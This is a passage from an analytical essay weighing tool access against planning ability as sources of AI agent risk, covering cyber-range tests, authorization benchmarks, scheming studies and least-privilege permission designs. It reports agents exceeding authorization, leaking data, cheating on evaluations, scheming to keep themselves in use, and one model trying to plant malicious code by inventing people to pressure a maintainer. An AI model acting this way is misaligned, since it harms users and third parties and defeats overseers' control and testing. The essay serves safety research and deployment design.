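Small experiments can also miss rare behaviour. If a model crossed once in 1,000 runs, a set of 52 runs would contain no crossing about 95 per cent of the time. Over a million jobs, the same model would cross about 1,000 times. That rate may be acceptable for an annoying mistake, but not for an action that could shut down a power grid. Yu and colleagues found high rates, but they wrote their prompts to put models under strain and expect fewer violations in everyday use.

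Most of the violations in these studies took a few steps with tools the researchers had supplied. The agents didn't have to obtain new access, hide their actions for weeks or keep going while people tried to stop them. The results are therefore most useful for predicting accidents and small abuses by office and coding agents, and much less useful for predicting the catastrophe Carlsmith describes.

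They also test only half of claim (b), that a little more access adds more danger than a little more planning ability. Measuring the effect of planning ability requires giving different models the same tasks and tools, as in AuthorizationBench, a test of how often agents exceed their authorization.

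## What changes when the tools stay the same and the model changes?

Giving the same tools to a better model can change the danger in two ways. The new model may be able to complete longer harmful sequences of actions, and it may be more or less inclined to start them. A test that only counts harmful outcomes can't separate these effects. Researchers can measure ability mostly on its own by telling every model to attack, and inclination by making a forbidden action so easy that any model could take it.

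### When every model is told to attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took the first approach with The Last Ones, a simulated company network. A full attack requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Every model starts with a connection to the network and the same goal, so the available actions are much the same for each model.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 also finished it in three of ten attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview in six. With so few attempts, chance alone could explain the difference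 between three and six, but the newer version was also the first model to complete a second exercise, Cooling Tower.

These gains needn't come from better planning. A model may stall because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long operation going, and the step counts don't show which. Comparing results on long and short exercises helps a little in telling these causes apart. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks that each test a particular skill. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled, and got only about as far as the older Opus 4.5. This suggests something besides hacking skill held it back, though AISI treats the comparison as weaker evidence because it has few long exercises.

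*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test by the security company Irregular of a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, found a similar pattern. Astra succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts at long scenarios, compared with 27 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The gains on short challenges were smaller. Success rates rose from 94 to 100 per cent in simulated network attacks, from 85 to 100 per cent in finding and exploiting flaws, and from 51 to 52 per cent in evasion. But small improvements compound over a long task. If a scenario had ten equally hard steps, raising the success rate at each step from 88 to 95 per cent would raise the overall rate from 28 to 60 per cent, even if planning did not improve.

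Whatever the cause, Mythos Preview got further than Opus 4.6 with the same network connection. It is unclear how much further it would get against a well-run company, because AISI's simulated networks have no defenders and don't penalize models for setting off alarms.

### More computation and longer tasks

The number of steps a model completes also depends on how much computation it can use. Mythos Preview was still completing further steps when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. A run of that size cost roughly 85 dollars with Opus 4.6. In separate tests with Irregular, AISI found that larger budgets helped newer models more than older ones, and that models solved some of the harder tasks only late in long runs.

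Operators grant a token budget just as they grant tools, but the budget mainly lets the system keep trying, so how much it adds depends on the model as well as the task. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that extra computation helps most when a system can check its own work, for example by running code. On a set of medical tasks, all the models stopped improving within the standard budget. Hacking gives quick feedback, so it is one of the activities where a larger budget is likely to add the most danger.

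AISI also measures time horizons, but at an 80 per cent success rate instead of 50. It gives every model the same simple scaffold and 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on short hacking tasks was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later did much better than that trend predicted. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. Each of these would take an expert at least eight hours, and the test can no longer measure the model's limit.

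METR's measurements of software work show a similar rise. AISI calculates from them that the 80 per cent horizon has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024, or roughly sevenfold growth a year. Including Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time to 4 months. METR has varied the scaffold more than AISI has, but it found no significant differences when it compared scaffolds, so scaffold changes are unlikely to explain much of the rise.

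### When the forbidden action is easy

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. Its benchmark, AuthorizationBench, has 286 tasks built from 44 real cases in which an agent did something its user hadn't authorized. In one task, the user asks the agent to find out why some code won't compile and to consult an online forum. One agent found the right fix but also posted sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

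No software blocks the unauthorized action in these tasks, and there is always an authorized way to finish. Zhang and colleagues checked both routes by having GPT-4.1 Mini, a small older model, carry out the steps. A lack of skill therefore doesn't explain why a model stays within its authorization.

The experiment covered four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three scaffolds, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took an unauthorized action in 19.2 per cent of them.

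| Model | Unauthorized, low effort | Unauthorized, high effort | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% | 83.1% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% | 94.8% |
| All four | 19.3% | 19.1% | 92.2% |

GLM 5.3 completed almost as many tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol but exceeded its authorization about one and a half times as often. Across the 24 combinations of model, effort and scaffold, the completion rate did not correlate with the rate of unauthorized actions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because three of the four models each completed about 95 per cent of the tasks and so differed little in competence.

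The scaffold made little difference on average. The rate was 18.1 per cent in OpenHands, 19.6 per cent in Anthropic's scaffold and 19.7 per cent in OpenAI's. But GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 18.9 per cent in Anthropic's scaffold and about 14 per cent in the other two. Each scaffold has its own instructions and file tools, so the test can't show which part caused this difference.

The prospect of direct harm also made little difference to how often agents took an unauthorized action. In 91 pairs of tasks, the action would do direct harm in one version but not in the other. Agents took it in 17.9 per cent of runs where it would do harm and 20.8 per cent of runs where it would not, a gap that could be due to chance.

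The situation mattered much more. Zhang and colleagues repeated 30 of the tasks three times with every combination of model, effort and scaffold. In 24.3 per cent of cases, at least one of the three runs included an unauthorized action. If each run had an independent 19 per cent chance of including one, the figure would be about 47 per cent. Agents therefore tend to exceed their authorization on the same tasks each time, so a single average rate is a poor guide to how a model will behave on a particular job.

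Agents that consulted the user before finishing had a lower rate of unauthorized actions (14.0 per cent) than those that did not (21.6 per cent). The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, scaffold, effort and type of task. Asking may well help, because the simulated user refused any unauthorized action that an agent proposed. But agents may also ask more often when they would have behaved well anyway. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both contacted the user and took an unauthorized action, the agent first contacted the user after that action. Real users may also reply more slowly than the simulated one, or approve requests without reading them.

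### Why reasoning effort is a poor substitute for planning ability

The average rates at low and high effort are nearly identical, but they combine opposite changes. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell at high effort in all three scaffolds, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose in all three. Both changes are statistically significant when the scaffolds are combined. The similar averages therefore don't show that better planning has no effect on whether an agent stays within its authorization.

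Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through a problem before it acts. It doesn't give the model new knowledge or skills, as further training might. The tasks were also short, with a limit of five minutes and 35 turns. Most models could do nearly all of them at low effort, so extra reasoning had little to improve.

The average completion rate fell from 94 per cent at low effort to 90 per cent at high effort. Most of the fall came from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which often kept exploring until it ran out of turns. Its completion rate in OpenHands dropped from 92.3 to 60.8 per cent. In one run, Gemini had to find a sales target in its own workspace but searched the user's home directory and read a private finance file. The search was both badly planned and unauthorized, and high effort made such searches more likely.

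Extra reasoning can also change what a model tends to do. It gives the model more chances to detect that an action is forbidden, but also more chances to produce a justification for it. An experimenter who raises the reasoning effort may therefore change both how well the model plans and what it tends to do.

### Explicit goals and model size

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily models scheme in 400 scenarios. In each, an agent has an ordinary task that it can complete honestly. The scenarios vary in whether the agent also has a long-term goal, such as keeping itself in use, whether failure has consequences for it, how much of its work is monitored, and whether it receives hints about how to pursue the goal.

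The long-term goal had by far the largest effect on whether agents schemed without hints. With no goal and no pressure, the five models schemed in 22 to 32 per cent of runs, and pressure alone added between 2 and 8.5 percentage points. Adding a long-term goal raised the rate to 81 per cent for Qwen3-8B, 79 per cent for Qwen3-32B, and about 75 per cent for o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Size made almost no difference between the two Qwen3 models, although Qwen3-32B is four times as large as Qwen3-8B.

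Hints supply part of the planning, and their effect differed between models. A light hint raised both Qwen models to about 99 per cent. OpenAI's o1 needed a detailed hint to reach 98 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached only 69 per cent with one. Monitoring didn't reliably reduce scheming. When o1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were told in their instructions that somebody was monitoring their actions but not their reasoning, the rate of scheming rose by about 5 percentage points.

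The absolute rates are probably much higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Ruan and colleagues kept only scenarios in which at least one of four models had already schemed. Their automated judge is also hard to trust. When they checked it against human labels on 250 runs, its accuracy and precision were both 83.03 per cent and it missed no scheming. Those results are possible only if it flagged every run, so the check doesn't show whether the judge can recognise a run without scheming.

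The effect of the goal is more credible than the rates, because the same judge scored the runs with and without the goal. Still, the goal came from the agent's instructions, so an agent that pursued it was partly doing what it was told. The result shows that explicit goals strongly affect what a model does, but not that models will form such goals themselves. All five models are well behind today's best, so the comparison of two Qwen models can't show whether much more capable models scheme more.

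### Successive models with the same access

AISI's hacking tests include more recent models and also show no simple relationship between ability and rule-breaking. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to a goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or forbidden by its rules. Every model tested attempted to cheat, but more capable models didn't do so more often. AISI concludes that the details of training, including alignment training, have a substantial effect. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, each over 475 runs. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

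Models can also behave very differently with the same wide access. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models on hacking exercises 122 times, with the internet deliberately left open and the developers' hacking safeguards switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions against real people and organisations that went beyond the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

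Every model had access, so access alone can't explain that difference. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. These problems make the figures weaker evidence for the size of the difference than for its existence.

Even for one pair of models, the direction of the change can depend on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol caused unauthorized transactions, data leaks or other unintended outcomes in 18.8 per cent of simulated office tasks, while Astra, the more capable model, did so in 3.4 per cent. In the ExploitGym test, which OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in, Sol attacked the surrounding infrastructure in 55.4 per cent of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra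 never did.

AISI then put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 simulations, and AISI found that it did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. When the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet, Astra did so in 2 of 500 simulations, with the same tools and abilities.

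### Propensity as a third factor

A harmful sequence happens only if a system starts it and then completes it:

probability of harm = probability of starting × probability of completing once started

Available actions and planning ability together determine most of the second probability. The first probability depends on propensity, and the evidence so far gives no reason to think it rises or falls predictably with ability. Assessors who leave out propensity can misjudge available actions and planning ability.

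Suppose one model starts a harmful sequence in 10 per cent of jobs and completes 27 per cent of those it starts, so 2.7 per cent of jobs end in harm. Its successor starts one in only 4 per cent of jobs but completes 59 per cent of those, so 2.4 per cent end in harm. Someone who compared only the outcomes would conclude that greater ability made no difference. If the successor instead started a harmful sequence in 20 per cent of jobs, 11.8 per cent would end in harm. That is more than four times the first model's rate, although the ability to complete the sequence only about doubled, so comparing outcomes would exaggerate the effect of ability.

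Propensity can distort the apparent effect of access in the same way. If a company gives a payment card to a model that never misuses it, the card looks harmless. Broad permissions would look safe in tests with the newer Claude models that declined to sabotage another agent's work, but the same permissions looked dangerous with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The three Claude models in Anthropic's July incidents all had internet access, but only one stopped because it recognised that its target was real.

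Propensity also affects measurements of ability. A model can look less able than it is if it refuses a task, or more able if it cheats and nobody catches it. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, so AISI had to repeat them to find out whether the model could do them. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

This makes claim (b), that a little more access adds more danger than a little more planning ability, hard to test. A researcher can add one tool without changing the model, but can't get a model that plans slightly better and is otherwise identical. The most practical approach is to estimate separately the probability that a model starts an attack and the probability that it completes one. AuthorizationBench helps with the first and AISI's exercises with the second, but they use different tasks, so researchers can't simply multiply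 the results. A model may also perform differently in an attack it starts itself than in one somebody ordered.

The probability of starting is also the harder of the two to establish by testing. Completing a 32-step attack without cheating proves that a model can do it, but a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently when it doesn't think it is being tested. Apollo Research tested Astra before its release and found that, at the highest effort setting, the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6 per cent of samples. Apollo also had little time for its tests, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

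## What does limiting a system's actions achieve, and what does it cost?

Deployers can control what a system is able to do, even though tests can seldom establish what the model inside it will try to do. Limits on access also work regardless of what causes the harm. *AI Safety – Analyse Affordances* gives the example of a system that inserts a backdoor (a hidden means of access) into software. The cause might be a misaligned model, a user who got around its safeguards, or an accident, but requiring someone to review the code before it goes live helps in every case. When a harm has only a few causes, though, the essay suggests that addressing them directly may be better.

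### Limits that don't depend on measuring ability

Stix and colleagues build a framework on this advantage. They think limits would ideally depend on a system's capabilities, but in late 2025 they found too little agreement to make that practical. Researchers disagreed about which capabilities a system needs to cause a loss of control, and which smaller skills make up each one. Companies' thresholds also differed. Anthropic's threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, while Google DeepMind's was met once AI had substantially accelerated AI development. Nobody had worked out how to set a threshold for two moderate capabilities that are dangerous together.

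The framework from Stix and colleagues starts with the *deployment context*, the combination of a setting and a use. A system that transcribes old documents for an army poses much less risk than one that helps choose targets, though both are in a military setting. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and spread before people have time to respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research. They would reject a few uses outright, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

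Next, the deployer asks of each affordance whether the task needs it and what else it would make possible. The deployer then uses permissions to narrow the affordances that remain. For example, a system that has to read a social media site doesn't need permission to post on it. The deployer should also consider whether a more capable system could persuade its users to grant it more, and should repeat the whole process at set intervals and whenever the risks change.

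### An agent that manages a company's email

Stix and colleagues illustrate the framework with an agent that looks after an inbox. Suppose a furniture shop wants such an agent to summarise and answer the 200 emails it gets from customers each day. The inbox contains names, addresses and complaints, so a leak would be embarrassing and possibly illegal, but it would be unlikely to endanger anyone. The same software in the inbox of a women's refuge would be in a high-stakes context. The shop might decide as follows:

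| Access | Decision | What the shop gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Reading email | Only the conversation the agent is answering | Knowledge of the customer's earlier conversations |
| Sending email | Automatic replies to the customer who wrote; staff approve anything else | Some staff time |
| Deleting email | No, but the agent can archive | Almost nothing |
| Internet | No | Facts that staff haven't supplied |
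| Company files | One folder that only staff can add to | Staff have to keep the folder up to date |
| Calendar | Free and busy times, without details | Almost nothing |
| Attachments | PDFs and photos below a size limit | Other kinds of file |
| Asking staff for more access | Not at first | Help with unusual requests |

Most of these decisions follow the original example, but the rule for sending email is different. Stix and colleagues suggest requiring approval before each message goes out. At 30 seconds per email, approvals would take the shop's staff an hour and 40 minutes a day, and they might soon start approving messages without reading them.

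These limits also help against attackers, whom Stix and colleagues leave out of their example. Suppose a stranger's email contains hidden instructions to send out customer data. The agent can't read any other conversation and can reply only to the stranger, so the stranger could learn at most the contents of the shared folder and the shop's free times. The agent could still promise the stranger a refund, because that requires only a reply.

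### Two weaknesses that grow with time

Stix and colleagues concede that the framework has two long-term weaknesses. First, limits make a system less useful, and as systems improve, companies and governments will have stronger economic and strategic reasons to loosen the limits, even in high-stakes contexts. Second, far more advanced systems may persuade people to grant them more access, or may get around the limits on their own, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

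They expect these pressures to produce a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced system has, or could get, everything else it needs to cause a loss of control, so a malfunction would be enough. They argue that a loss of control would then be very likely eventually, because nobody can guarantee that the system will never malfunction.

That conclusion depends on how the risk changes over time. If it stays at 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one disaster in a century is 63 per cent. But if it starts at 1 per cent and better safeguards halve it every year, the total chance never reaches 2 per cent. Temporary limits on access can therefore be very valuable if people use the time to reduce the risk in other ways.

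### Least privilege when the task keeps changing

The computer security principle of *least privilege*, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, is to restrict permissions to the minimum a task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that people rarely achieve it. The principle is easiest to apply when an administrator knows the task in advance. A payroll program does the same job every month, so the administrator can list the files it needs. An office agent might draft a contract and then book a flight, so the permissions it needs are harder to list beforehand.

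It can be hard to predict what access an agent will need, even for a single task. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes an agent that a programmer asks to write tests for a new feature. The agent decides to read a design document on a shared drive, then hands the finished code to another agent, which submits it. Nobody specified these steps beforehand, and the drive and the code store have separate permission systems. The contents of a typical access token can't change after it is issued. A token that covers only the steps the programmer foresaw leaves the agent stuck, while one that covers everything the agent might need is far too broad.

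Ibrahim and Li propose treating each delegation as a kind of contract instead of relying on a fixed token. Software checks the contract's conditions, such as a ten-second expiry time, whenever the agent acts. An agent that passes work to another must give it narrower access than its own. Ibrahim and Li also recommend limiting which resources an agent can access, for example by letting it edit proposals but not budgets, because nobody can list every action it might take.

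*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies five levels at which a deployer has to apply least privilege, and choosing which tools to provide is only one of them. For an agent that pays suppliers, the deployer must decide whether the payment tool is available at all, whether the current step calls for it, which suppliers and amounts are acceptable, how much of the bank's response the model receives, and how much access the agent can give to other agents.

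Some newer systems automatically decide what access to allow as a task proceeds, based on the user's request. But requests can be ambiguous, and an attacker who can alter the request can make it require more access than the user intended.

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that a task can also have several minimal sets of permissions. For example, the furniture shop's agent could locate a customer's sofa through either the order database or the shop's account with the delivery company. The database exposes other customers' addresses, while the account might let the agent redirect deliveries. Either is enough for the task and neither includes the other, so least privilege doesn't determine which to grant. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access.

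*PRISM* (2026) removes tools and measures how much the chance of completing the task changes. If an agent handles 90 per cent of refunds with a payment tool and none without it, the tool is necessary. But removing one tool at a time can mislead. If the agent can answer a customer using either the order database or the delivery account, removing only one has no effect, so each looks unnecessary, even though the agent can't answer without at least one of them.

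Testing every combination of tools is impractical, since 20 tools can be combined in more than a million ways. *PRISM* instead trains a model on the results from some combinations to predict the rest. It then assigns tool access based on the task description before work starts, which is a drawback if the task changes halfway through.

Unneeded access matters more because agents tend to use it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30 per cent of the time. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* found that prompt instructions only slightly reduced such choices once ordinary tools had temporarily failed. A separate defence reduced them substantially without harming the models' general capabilities.

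### When users write the rules

Users know what they want better than an administrator does, so one option is to let them set the permissions themselves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 American adults who didn't work in the software industry. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven of these, such as booking a ride to the airport, were required for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

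Yan compared three ways of giving permission. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. Members of the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and always went ahead.

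| | Approve every action | Model refers some actions | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreaching requests approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The participants who wrote their own rules were the least protected, though after statistical correction only their difference from the first group was reliable. Required actions mostly went ahead in all three groups. Writing rules cut the number of requests, but once Yan included the time spent setting the rules, the time saved was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants in all three groups felt similarly in control.

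The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then usually said yes. They explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. Some of those approvals may have been sensible. All 31 participants who were asked to allow a call to the airport to confirm the flight agreed, and many users would welcome such a call. The approvals for reading private messages, given by 17 of the 23 participants who were asked, are harder to call sensible.

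The higher approval rate may partly reflect who received the requests, because participants who chose "never" for private information weren't asked about it. That can't explain much of the difference for spending, because 31 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Those 31 approved the lounge pass 61 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent among participants who were asked to approve every action.

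The simulation had no real stakes and covered only one day. Yan also added participants to the third group after the initial random assignment. The result was similar without them, but excluding them left only 16 people in the group.

### What the limits cost

Yan's results also show that limits block fewer required actions when they fit the task better. Participants wrote 16 "never" rules. Ten concerned private information, which the day's tasks never required, and these blocked 20 overreaching actions without blocking any required ones. The other six blocked 11 overreaching actions and 11 required ones. A rule against all spending, for example, prevents both overreaching purchases, such as the lounge pass, and required ones, such as the ride to the airport.

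The model that referred actions to participants did better than the participants. It flagged all seven overreaching actions and only three of the 11 required ones. If the software had refused every action the model flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach but also blocked those three required actions. The test was small, since the model judged each of the 18 scripted actions only once.

Yan measured another trade-off by having a model sort 120 tools by their likely consequences and simulating a "never" rule for each type of action. The model missed 14 per cent of the tools that a rule should have stopped and stopped 4 per cent of those it should have allowed. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the share missed to 11 per cent but caused needless requests for 7 per cent of the harmless tools.

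Some limits don't reduce performance, and may even improve it. In Kanchi's security experiment, a fixed rule against interfering with another agent's work let every agent finish on time, though it left another way to cause harm. A drop in measured performance can also be misleading. One model solved fewer coding problems without GitHub because it could no longer copy the official solutions.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure these drawbacks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends reporting wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users, as well as the proportion of attacks stopped.

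### The argument that systems allowed to act will win

Competition may lead developers to remove limits that make AI systems less useful. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes this argument against the strictest limit, which is to let a system advise people but never act. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates and displays the best route but leaves the driver to decide. Gwern calls such systems *tool AIs* and systems that carry out their own decisions *agent AIs*.

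Gwern's first argument is economic. When people speed up one part of a process, the other parts increasingly limit its overall speed, a principle known as Amdahl's law. If human approval takes up a fraction *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. Suppose the furniture shop's agent drafts a reply in two minutes and an employee approves it in one. Even if drafting became instant, the process would only be three times as fast. A company therefore gains more from removing the employee as the AI improves.

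People may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern gives the example of chess in which each player uses a chess program. At first, human judgement improved the programs' play, but from about 2007 human mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided games. High-frequency trading firms also can't use many human checks, so Gwern doesn't find Knight Capital's loss very surprising.

The second argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose its next action can decide which data to collect, how long to spend on a problem and which experiment to run. A programmer trying to find which of 1,000 successive versions of a program introduced a fault needs about ten tests if each is chosen based on the last result, but must test nearly every version if all the tests are chosen in advance. An adviser could tell a person which test to run each time, but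 waiting for the person brings back the delay. Gwern adds that an agent can always match a tool by choosing not to act, if it has learned when acting doesn't help.

*Tools want to become agents* makes a related argument. Suppose someone asks an advisory system for the best plan that uses the resources they control. The system is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. It could honestly recommend this without trying to gain access, and its owner might well follow the advice.

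Both of Gwern's arguments are strong against systems that only advise, but much weaker against least privilege. Software can check a spending cap almost instantly, without a person approving each payment, so Amdahl's law hardly applies. Knight could have capped its router's trading without noticeably slowing it down.

The argument about intelligence also uses "action" broadly. Many of Gwern's examples, such as a model choosing which parts of its input to concentrate on, take place inside the computation or during training. A model can do all of this without an email account or a payment card. If it needs to experiment, it can often use a copy of the real system. The drawback of narrow access is that a person has to step in or widen the permissions when something unexpected happens.

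Deployers seem to have largely abandoned systems that only advise. Downloads have shifted towards tools that act, and companies have loosened their approval rules. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book about the dangers of advanced AI, attributes the move towards agents to business sense and user demand.

Deployers still use some limits, though. Most of the tool calls in Anthropic's data came from agents with some apparent safeguard, and OpenAI and Meta check purchases by their consumer agents. Companies seem unwilling to accept the loss from approving every step, but this evidence doesn't show whether those that restrict their agents' tools lose money or customers as a result.

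### How rules treat access and planning

Rules could counter this competitive pressure, but those for AI models focus more on capability than on access. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" required for this classification if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold doesn't directly measure planning ability or access.

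The European Commission can also designate a model individually if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria in Annex XIII begin with the model's size, its training data and the computation used to train it. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory text, also mentions the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. The Commission advises that autonomy or tool use can be decisive, so access to tools could bring a model under the stricter rules even if its training computation fell below the threshold. But the overall emphasis is still on capability. According to Recital 110, systemic risk increases with a model's capabilities and reach, and autonomy and access to tools influence it.

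The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists both factors as possible sources of risk. Its 14 capabilities include long-horizon planning and the ability to use tools. Its affordances include access to tools, computing power and physical systems, as well as the level of human oversight. The chapter doesn't rank these sources, but under the Code a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, so the Code wouldn't cover a weak model with dangerous access. The chapter's chairs describe the Code as voluntary, one way for providers to comply with the AI Act.

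Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability framework, by Khoo and colleagues, is for organisations that use agents, and it lists planning and access together as capabilities. Planning is a "cognitive" capability, payments and internet access are "interaction" capabilities, and running code is an "operational" one. The framework uses "capability" to mean what a system can do with its tools, which is closer to Sharkey and colleagues' contextual capabilities than to skill alone.

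An organisation using the framework keeps a register of risks. Each entry links part of the system to a way it could fail and the possible harm, and lists recommended controls. For example, an agent with access to a database might overwhelm it with repeated queries. Systems with more capabilities get stricter controls, but the framework has no general rule for weighing better planning against wider access.

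The *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* tells developers and operators to grant an AI system permissions on other systems only "as required for functionality", and to assess the risks.

| | Who it applies to | Planning ability | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Providers of general-purpose models | Counts as part of capability | One criterion for designating a model individually |
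| EU Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk | Listed as a capability | Listed as an affordance |
| Singapore's framework | Organisations that use agents | Listed as a capability | Mostly listed as capabilities |
| UK cyber security code, permissions rule | Developers and operators | Not a factor | Only what the system needs to function |

This division makes some sense, because a provider can test how well its model plans but can't know which bank account a customer will connect it to. The customer knows about the account but can rarely test the model properly. But under this division, a company can give an ordinary model far too much access without coming under the EU's systemic-risk rules. Preventing an accident like the one at PocketOS then depends on the permissions the company sets, or on whoever supplies the tools.
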